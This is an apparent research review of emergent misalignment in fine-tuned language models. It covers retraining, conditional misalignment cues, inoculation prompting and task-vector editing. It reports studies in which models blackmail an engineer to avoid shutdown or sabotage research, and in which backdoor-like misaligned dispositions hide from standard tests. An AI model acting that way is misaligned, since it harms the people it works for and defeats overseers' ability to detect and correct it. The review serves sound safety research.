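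Four large models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan flora. They answered each question ten times per person before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% with insecure code. It also rose to 48% with secure code, so part of the change came from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code was secure. The contrast was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code and fell slightly, to 27%, after secure code.

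Repeated answers also became less consistent. The researchers measured consistency as the inverse of the average spread between repetitions. Averaged across the four models, it fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. A 75% fall corresponds to a spread four times as large. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without error, so it had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions.

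To look for the damage inside a model, Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 personas. They counted the dimensions along which the personas effectively differed:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Two components with variances of 2 and 2 give 16/8 = 2 effective dimensions, while variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6. After training on insecure code, the number of effective dimensions at the last layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. If training had only shifted every persona by the same amount toward a villain, the variances would have stayed the same, so this number would not have changed either.

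This is evidence of more than a uniform shift, but the effect is small. The models trained on insecure and secure code differed by only about half a percentage point on average across all 94 layers, and the researchers trained one model of each kind. A change concentrated in the last layers could reflect how the model words its answers more than how it represents people.

The questionnaire results are another argument against a simple switch to a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated these values high, along with nearly everything else. Like other self-reports, these answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do, but they differ from those of the villains the researchers tried.

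Costa and Vicente accept that the assistant could move toward a darker character while all the characters the model can play become less distinct. The relative size of the two effects matters for editing, because a developer could hope to counteract an overactive persona by changing a few features, but subtracting a direction would not restore distinctions that training had blurred. OpenAI's success in realigning models with a single assistant feature suggests that much of the visible misbehavior depends on which character the assistant adopts, but it does not show that the realigned models can play other characters as well as before.

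Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that could distinguish between the two accounts. Developers would train a model on harmful data while penalizing any change in how it answers questionnaires in character. If the assistant still became misaligned while its other personas stayed distinct and consistent, the collapse would be a side effect of harmful training, and an edit could remove the misalignment without reversing the collapse.

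## Whether brief retraining removes a disposition or hides it

Developers can try to correct a misaligned model by fine-tuning it again on good examples, which doesn't require knowing its features. Wang and colleagues did this with a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 steps, the copy trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, and the researchers describe the one remaining case as ambiguous. The copy trained on health advice did so 0.5% of the time, although its new data had nothing to do with code.

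Each step used four examples, so 35 steps should have used 140. The paper's text gives 120, while its summary table lists 200 as the number that fully suppressed the misalignment. Even 200 is at most a thirtieth of the number of examples that caused the misalignment.

The recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests, where every kind of misbehavior became rarer but some remained above their original levels after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on the original subject reverses more of what the bad data did, while retraining on another subject mainly stops the bad behavior from spreading.

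### What a quick reversal can show

Training an emergently misaligned model on a hundred or so examples of secure code changes how it answers questions about money or world domination. This suggests that the bad answers share a cause and that a little training is enough to shift it. If they were many separate habits, training on code should not affect answers on unrelated subjects. A shared cause also fits the evidence that features such as the toxic persona can increase or reduce misalignment.

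But retraining doesn't show where the disposition is located. It adjusts many weights at once, and it could work by weakening the bad persona or, as with OpenAI's assistant feature, by strengthening the helpful one. It could also teach the model to behave well only on the kinds of prompts used in retraining. Any of these would bring the misalignment score close to zero.

Features of the data unrelated to morality can also make a correction look more powerful than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become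 misaligned again.

The paper's abstract also says that the rapid realignment itself largely disappears when lengths are matched. The results in the body mainly support the narrower point about immunity, and they come from one model and eight test questions. Still, anyone measuring how quickly a model recovers should check that the good and bad examples differ only in what they advise.

The original model could be misaligned, so the fact that a realigned model can be misaligned again does not show that traces of the first misalignment remained. A better test would be whether the second round takes fewer bad examples than the first. Rao and colleagues looked for such traces, but the problem with answer length makes their first set of results hard to use for this purpose.

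### What remains after 10,000 good examples

Another way to look for a remnant is to change the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. They then asked the models eight questions from the original research on emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question with and without an added instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure code data.

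After retraining on 10,000 chat examples, the model looked aligned on the normal questions. With the coding instruction, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, mostly on two of the eight questions. The paper describes this as ten times the normal rate, but it gives that rate as 0%, near zero and 0.1% in different places, so the ratio is uncertain. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the coding instruction.

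The remaining misalignment is rare. The researchers collected 100 answers per question from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. The questions were also chosen to bring out misalignment, so the rate in ordinary coding work could well be lower. But the result shows that retraining hid part of the disposition instead of removing it, and that the standard questions could not detect the hidden part.

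Dubiński and colleagues explain the remnant by dividing the effect of bad training into a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to particular contexts. A simple model shows why retraining might reduce one and spare the other. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of an aligned answer) are

b + c·k

where k is 1 if the prompt contains a coding cue and 0 if it doesn't. Here b is the general tendency and c is the extra tendency tied to code. With b = −1.4 and c = 2, the model gives misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary prompts and 65% of coding prompts, which are the rates Dubiński and colleagues cite for GPT-4o after training on insecure code.

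One step of training on an aligned answer lowers b in proportion to p and c in proportion to p·k, where p is the current probability of a misaligned answer. In chat examples k is 0, so c stays the same however many examples there are. In coding examples k is 1, so b and c fall equally.

| | b | c | Ordinary prompt | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After insecure code | −1.4 | 2 | 20% | 65% |
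| After retraining on chat | −7 | 2 | 0.09% | 0.67% |
| After retraining on secure code instead | −5.4 | −2 | 0.45% | 0.06% |

In a real network, different contexts share weights, so training on chat will also have some effect on coding prompts. But Dubiński and colleagues observed a gap of roughly ten times, which is fairly close to the sevenfold gap in the second row. Training on chat may therefore have greatly reduced the general tendency and left the code-specific one nearly intact, although ten misaligned answers are too few to be confident of this. The last row could also explain why Wang and colleagues' model wrote less insecure code after retraining on secure code than after retraining on health advice.

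### Mixing good and bad data

The remnant is much larger when a model is trained on good and bad data in the same run. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. On the normal questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the coding instruction, it gave them 22.3% of the time when 20% of the data was insecure code and 25.0% of the time when 90% was. For GPT-4.1, those rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

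The simple model suggests a reason for the difference. In a mixed run, the insecure code keeps raising b + c while the good chat keeps lowering b, so the best fit has a low b and a high c. Training thus rewards the network for learning when to misbehave. When the good data comes afterwards, no insecure code remains to keep the bad behavior in place.

This may also explain why Wang and colleagues' mixtures could cause misalignment on ordinary questions. The mixtures combined insecure code with secure code, so a coding context did not indicate which kind of answer to give. Dubiński and colleagues found that 5% insecure code mixed with chat is enough to produce misaligned answers in Python format. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise at the same proportion, which may have been an early sign of a similar tendency that ordinary questions did not trigger.

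The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Without any mention of fish in the prompts, its accuracy on TruthfulQA was the same as before training, so the usual check for truthfulness would not have caught the problem.

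### Cues that developers might not think to test

Even training on the educational version of the insecure code, which had seemed safe, can cause misalignment. In GPT-4.1, Dubiński and colleagues raised the rate of misaligned answers from near zero to an average of 7.1% by presenting the test questions as material for a class. The same framing produced a rate of only 0.3% in GPT-4o, so the effect varies between models.

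It can be hard to guess which cues matter. A common way to prevent emergent misalignment is inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look expected, then leave it out afterwards. The researchers tried this with training data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same unusual format as those 90 examples. With inoculation, most of the models almost never did.

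The inoculation instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the researchers put it back, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, an instruction with the opposite meaning but most of the same words. The results differed widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt left a much narrower set of triggers.

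Some changes to training reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although data in the same format without the reasoning lowered it to 6.3%.

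Conditional misalignment complicates editing as well as testing. Researchers who look for a direction by comparing good and bad behavior would first need to know the cue, because a conditionally misaligned model may not behave badly on ordinary prompts. Dubiński and colleagues note that developers who haven't seen the bad data are unlikely to guess the cue, and that searching through all possible cues may be impractical.

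Research on internal mechanisms offers some hope that the conditional part could be edited separately. Dubiński and colleagues cite evidence from Anna Soligo and colleagues that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations. But they also cite a study of backdoors (behaviors a model shows only after a specific trigger) that made models switch languages. Many of the attention heads that responded to the trigger also represented the output language in normal use, so removing them could damage ordinary abilities.

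Attempts to erase knowledge have led to a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap report that the more generalizable kind of unlearning appears to work through backdoor-like mechanisms. Dispositions differ from knowledge, but further training can apparently restrict when either one shows without removing it.

### How widely corrective training generalizes

A developer who can't list every context in which a model behaves badly needs training that also improves behavior in contexts the training doesn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of training using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main test averaged results across three scenarios, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

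The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong, which lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers under an instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers the assistant took the same correct action but also explained its ethical reasons, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

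| Training data | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data in the last row was much less like the test. In every conversation, a user faced an ethical problem and Claude gave advice, whereas in the test Claude had to choose its own actions and could use tools. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last stage of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this stage, the misalignment rate was 19%.

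Results on other tests are better evidence of whether the disposition changed. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in an audit covering a wider range of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the artificial dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Training directly on a test can therefore stop the test from detecting a problem that still exists in other situations.

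In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised corrective training for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

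In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

Lindsey is less optimistic. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. These assessments can all be correct, because researchers tried many methods and the successful ones were the best of them. Kutasov and colleagues' first and most obvious attempt barely worked. Even a broad set of benchmarks can miss a disposition that depends on an unusual cue, as the fish recipes show.

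The effects of corrective training also have to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it encouraged the same behavior as the earlier training. Anthropic notes that the tests of the automated methods did not include extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which might be the training most likely to bring back a model's old behavior.

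### Dispositions formed over longer training

The misalignment in most of these retraining experiments came from a short round of fine-tuning on an otherwise well-behaved model, so it may be unusually easy to undo. Wang and colleagues write that their results apply to this specific kind of misalignment and do not show that light fine-tuning can correct every kind. They also note that a realistic training process may be longer and broader than theirs and may change a model's representations more.

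*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) strengthens the objection. It tested models at many points during fine-tuning and found that they master the narrow task first and become misaligned only late in training. If so, retraining may need to undo only the most recent changes. But Rao and colleagues saw misalignment rise almost as soon as they began training on risky financial advice, so the late onset may depend on the data.

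A recently misaligned model also has a good state to return to. GPT-4o had been through extensive training as a helpful assistant before anyone trained it on insecure code, and a few steps of retraining may have restored that earlier behavior. There may be no such state for a goal that developed alongside a model's abilities. Jiaming Ji and colleagues, whose work Rao and colleagues discuss, argue that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, and more strongly as models and their training data grow. If so, retraining could easily undo a disposition added late in training but would have difficulty changing one formed early.

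Some evidence comes from longer and more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned as a result. Safety training based on human feedback brought misalignment to zero in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. This is much more than the 0.41% left by the insecure code, and it appeared in ordinary agentic work, without any odd formatting instruction.

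The blackmail in Kutasov and colleagues' tests probably originated even earlier, in pretraining. They conclude that Claude had learned there, perhaps from science fiction, how an AI in a dramatic story tends to behave. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, so it did little to change this expectation in situations where the model could use them. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was also more misaligned when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Yet training on 3 million tokens of advice nearly eliminated the misbehavior on the main test, so a disposition that originates in pretraining is not necessarily hard to suppress.

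A disposition from fine-tuning can also be hard to remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the bad behavior could persist through further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train against it. How long a disposition took to form may therefore matter less than whether the corrective training covers the situations in which it appears.

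## Adding and subtracting whole sets of weights

Corrective training can fail in situations that the good examples don't cover. Another approach is to train a copy of the model to behave badly on purpose, record how its weights changed, and then change the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this kind of edit. They called the change in the weights a task vector:

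τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, so τ has one entry for every weight. To edit a model, they add a multiple of the vector:

θ(new) = θ + λτ

They choose λ by trying several values on data held back for the purpose. If θ is the original model, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights away from it. The method allows three operations:

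- **Adding** several task vectors gives one model several skills. When Ilharco and colleagues added vectors from pairs of image-classification tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models.
- **Negating** a task vector makes the model worse at the task, or less inclined to the behavior, that the fine-tuning taught.
- **Forming analogies** means estimating a vector from three related ones. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ(C) + τ(B) − τ(A) should help with D. In one test, a small language model learned to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews from labeled Amazon reviews and unlabeled text from both sites. The analogy raised its accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training on labeled Yelp reviews.

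The models must also share a starting point. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's behavior. The same position in two independently trained networks can therefore hold unrelated weights. Copies fine-tuned from one original mostly keep its ordering, so their weights correspond.

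### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and two behaviors, insulting users and chatting casually. If each behavior has its own weight, the insult score is w₁ and the chat score is w₂. The original weights are (2, 2). Fine-tuning on insults raises only w₁, to 4, so the task vector, which is the change in weights, is (2, 0). Subtracting it from the original weights gives (0, 2), which stops the insults and leaves casual chat unchanged.

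Now suppose the insult score is w₁ + w₂ and the chat score is still w₂, perhaps because both behaviors draw on slang. Original weights of (0, 2) give the same two scores as before. Both weights contribute equally to insults, so gradient descent raises them equally, say to (2, 4), and the task vector is (2, 2). Subtracting half of it from the original weights gives (−1, 1), which stops the insults but also halves the chat score.

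| | Weights | Insults | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, original | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Separate weights, minus (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Shared weight, original | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Shared weight, minus half of (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Shared weight, minus (2, 0) | (−2, 2) | 0 | 2 |

The last row shows that an edit can change one behavior without changing the other, even when the two share a weight. The task vector is not such an edit because fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way increases insults fastest, and the training data includes nothing that would keep casual chat unchanged.

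### Making GPT-2 less toxic

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and used a classifier to check a thousand outputs for toxicity. They measured fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

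| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |

Subtraction removed five sixths of the toxic outputs and raised perplexity by about 3%. It did better on both measures than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. The model in the last row produced no toxic outputs only because training had destroyed its ability to write.

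The side effects were also small for image classifiers. In the largest one, negation lowered average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy equally, but lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks only to 60.9%.

These are good results, but perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a weak test of side effects, because it would barely change even if the edit changed how the model reasons or its other dispositions.

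### Separating toxicity from what other training shares

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad et al., 2025) used broader tests and a larger model, Llama 2 7B. Subtracting a toxic task vector greatly reduced toxicity on one benchmark but barely reduced it on another. It also lowered the model's average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge from 35.9 to 31.5.

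They attribute this to a component that task vectors have in common. Fine-tuning on almost any text presumably adjusts some general machinery for handling language, and subtracting the whole vector disturbs that machinery too. To find the shared component, they compared the toxic vector with vectors from seven public models that other people had fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and general instructions. For each weight matrix, the comparison works as follows:

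1. Find the column space of each task vector, which is the set of output directions that the change in this matrix can affect. Build a projection P that keeps only the part of a vector lying in that space.
2. Multiply two projections together. A direction that lies in both spaces passes through P₁P₂ unchanged and has an eigenvalue of 1, while a direction found in only one space shrinks. The researchers count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees between the spaces.
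3. Project the toxic vector onto the shared directions and subtract the result from it. What remains is the component unique to toxicity, and only this is subtracted from the model.

In the two-weight example, if fine-tuning the model for casual chat produced the vector (0, 3), one could remove the part of (2, 2) that lies along it. That part is (0, 2), and removing it leaves (2, 0), the clean edit.

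| | ToxiGen (toxicity) | RealToxicityPrompts (toxicity) | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique component subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two scores for reasoning and knowledge because the researchers made a separate toxic vector for each toxicity benchmark. The 47% reduction in the paper's abstract is a 47-point drop on ToxiGen, or 59% of the original score.

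Control scores declined fastest when the researchers compared the toxic vector with only two models, and more slowly as they added more. This makes sense because the method can identify only what the toxic vector shares with the models in the comparison. If none of those models had altered some useful ability, the method would treat any effect on that ability as part of toxicity. To remove sycophancy without also removing tact and encouragement, which overlap with it, developers would probably need to include models trained for those traits.

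### Training toward a trait and away from it

A different way to clean up a task vector is to make two of them with opposite aims. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a post on research from the MATS training program, calls this contrastive weight steering. As with a trait vector, the model first answers simple questions under opposite instructions. The researchers remove the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. They then subtract one change from the other:

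w = τ₊ − τ₋ = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding a multiple of w to the model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Anything both copies learn, such as the usual length of an answer, cancels out when one task vector is subtracted from the other. For example, if the task vectors are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), their difference is (4, 0). But if the trait shares weights with another behavior, the effect on that behavior does not cancel. In the shared-weight example, training toward and away from insults could give (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and their difference, (4, 4), would still affect casual chat.

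The researchers compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a trait vector to the activations. On sycophancy tests unlike the training data, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. It also did better on arithmetic problems in which users proposed an answer. The users' answers were always right during training but always wrong in the test, so a model that had learned to agree with users would fail.

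The misalignment experiments steered models toward "evilness" and asked them to choose between ethical and unethical actions. Weight steering generalized better than activation steering when models answered multiple-choice questions directly. When models reasoned in writing first, activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning, although the results depended heavily on the format of the question.

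Another experiment used a model that had learned never to refuse from training on mathematics problems, and tested whether a narrow set of extremely harmful requests could be used to restore its refusals. On harmful questions written as mathematics problems, weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing refusals into the mathematics training also generalized surprisingly far, so ordinary training remains a serious alternative.

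The post tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, and its main comparison used one type of activation steering. A commenter who tried weight steering on a small model found that it beat a carefully written prompt and five other methods but did worse than eight methods that act on activations. The comparison figures came from a different model, so this is only a rough check.

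In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared weight steering with activation steering more systematically. They tried to make six chat models refuse more crime-related requests without refusing harmless ones. With contrastive weight steering, applied only to the MLP output matrices, the models refused 71% to 87% of the criminal requests and 3% to 18% of the harmless ones. With activation steering, they refused 65% to 90% and 22% to 68%. Applying activation steering only to suspicious prompts removed much of the difference in some models. With this conditional steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 82% of the criminal requests and 2% of the harmless ones, but a smaller Llama model still refused 49% of the harmless ones.

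Weight steering may have an advantage over activation steering because its effect depends on the input. Activation steering adds the same vector to every activation, while a change ΔW to a weight matrix adds ΔW·x, which varies with the incoming activation x. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that activation steering can be viewed as a weight update confined to a single direction.

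The vectors can also help with monitoring. The MATS researchers measured the cosine similarity between the "evil" weight vector and the change fine-tuning made to a model's weights. With a few exceptions, this distinguished training that causes emergent misalignment from harmless training, without requiring a prompt on which the model misbehaved. That would be useful for conditional misalignment, where developers may not know the cue that triggers the bad behavior. But the harmful training data they tested was already known to cause broad misalignment, and subtler cases could be harder to detect.

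### When the arithmetic works

One explanation of task arithmetic is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's outputs change in proportion to the weights. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this with image classifiers by replacing each fine-tuned model with its linear approximation around the original weights. The approximations were much less accurate on the tasks than the fine-tuned models, so proportional change can't be the whole explanation.

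They propose a different condition, called weight disentanglement. Suppose someone adds several task vectors τₜ to the original weights θ₀, each multiplied by its own αₜ. For a disentangled model f and an input x,

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) if x belongs to task t, and f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

In other words, each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. If the tasks are recognizing cars and reading house numbers, subtracting the car vector should not change any answers about house numbers. Researchers can measure how far a model falls short of this by counting the predictions for one task that change when they add the other task's vector.

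Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that this error was small near the original weights and grew when they applied the vectors at more than full strength. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which transfers such edits between different image models, shows the effect on negation. Subtraction at half strength lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At full strength, accuracy fell by 35.2 points on the unwanted task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on the control tasks. Stronger edits than that only damaged the model, lowering accuracy on all three tasks together.

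Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned networks that started from random weights, the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their task vectors gave a model that scored only 5.5%, about the same as guessing. Training can also strengthen disentanglement. By fine-tuning the linear approximation, they reduced accuracy on unwanted tasks to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary task vectors. Control scores were almost identical for the two methods. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) reports that negation was much harder in language models. The paper's best method cut accuracy on unwanted tasks from 65% to 11% in a large image model but only from 52% to 37% in a large language model.

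Dispositions pose a more basic difficulty because the definition assumes that tasks have separate inputs, as recognizing cars and reading house numbers do. Sycophancy and helpfulness can both affect the answer to the same question, so confining an edit to certain inputs would not separate them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, studied tasks that do overlap. They trained image models to tell odd digits from even ones, with the digit's color as an extra clue, and then tried to make a model forget one version of the task while keeping another. Two versions were aligned if color had the same meaning in both, contradictory if it had opposite meanings, and irrelevant to each other if color was a clue in only one.

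| Relation between the tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The result for contradictory tasks is far lower, presumably because the model still uses the color clue from the task it kept, which points to the wrong answer here. For aligned tasks, subtracting nothing worked best. Li and colleagues also proved, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that forgetting becomes harder as tasks become more aligned. If training a model to be more tactful also tends to make it more sycophantic, subtracting a sycophancy vector is likely to make the model less tactful.

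### Subtracting skills from a robot

Most of these experiments test single answers, but a disposition often matters over a long series of actions. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, subtracted task vectors from a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model had ten skills, such as opening a drawer, and they tested all ten after each subtraction.

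For five of the ten skills, subtraction suppressed the target skill while the other nine kept more than half of their normal success rate on average. It failed to suppress three others, and in the remaining two cases all ten skills collapsed. The researchers then adjusted the strength of the edit for each of the five suppressed skills and tested the edits from new starting positions. Each target skill failed in all 20 attempts, but the other nine kept only 52% of their normal success rate on average, ranging from 78% after the best edit to 4% after the worst.

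Combining edits did more damage. After the researchers subtracted the vectors for two skills one after the other, performance on all four skills they tested fell to zero. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) also warns that damage accumulates when developers repeatedly subtract task vectors from a language model. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to correct a model's character one trait at a time.

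The geometry of the vectors did not predict the damage either. Task vectors for different robot skills were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.01, yet subtracting one skill's vector often disrupted another skill. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that encouraging perpendicular weight vectors during training improves task arithmetic, so geometry may help, but it does not guarantee that an edit will leave other skills intact.

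The suppressed skill was also easy to bring back. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited robot again succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at the drawer task, while a model that had never learned the skill still failed every time. The researchers tested relearning for only this skill, but the result suggests that subtraction had hidden the skill rather than removed it.

### One direction, every weight

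A task vector is a single direction in a space with one dimension for every weight, so in a model with 7 billion weights it can have 7 billion nonzero entries. A disposition can therefore be edited with a task vector even if it isn't localized, just as it can with a direction in the activations.

A change to the weights can be simple to describe yet spread across much of a layer, as the theory of Li and colleagues shows. In their simplified transformer, a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, can replace each matrix in the task vector with little loss. But the rows that change substantially make up a fixed fraction of the MLP layer, however wide the layer is.

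The robot experiments suggest the same thing. When Wang, Guo and colleagues edited only one band of layers in the language part of the model, the model kept 91% of its success at the unwanted skill on average, whereas editing all the layers eliminated the skill. They caution that this doesn't prove the skill is distributed, because each band received a smaller change than the whole model did. Some edits need far fewer weights. Kasliwal and colleagues made refusal more selective by changing less than 5% of them. A direction in the activations also doesn't necessarily identify the right change to the weights. Nadaf prevented training from changing the output matrices along a persona subspace, and the model still became just as misaligned.

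Developers can use a task vector without knowing where a disposition is stored, which makes the method practical now. But they have to train a copy of the model to have the disposition, and that copy may not be bad in the same way as the model they want to correct. Subtracting a vector made from toxic comments still reduced the toxicity GPT-2 had learned in pretraining. A hidden goal would be harder to imitate, and *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* acknowledges that its vectors may counteract only the kinds of misalignment that people can recognize.

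## Whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is stored

A task vector changes almost every weight, so its success is no evidence of where a behavior is stored. Smaller edits seem more informative. If researchers turn a behavior off by changing a few neurons or a fraction of a percent of the weights, and the same change to randomly chosen ones has no effect, it is natural to conclude that the behavior is stored in the part they changed. Researchers often check their methods this way, by predicting where a behavior is stored, editing that place, and counting the expected change in behavior as confirmation.

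A successful edit shows where a behavior is stored only if no equally small edit elsewhere could have had the same effect. A random control shows only that one kind of edit fails in most places, and a better-designed edit might succeed there. A successful edit might also leave the original mechanism intact and add something that outweighs it.

### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Facts make a good first test because the right and wrong answers are only a word or two long. ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, replaces a fact by making a rank-one change to the output matrix of one MLP block. Meng's group used causal tracing to choose the block. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best place to edit.

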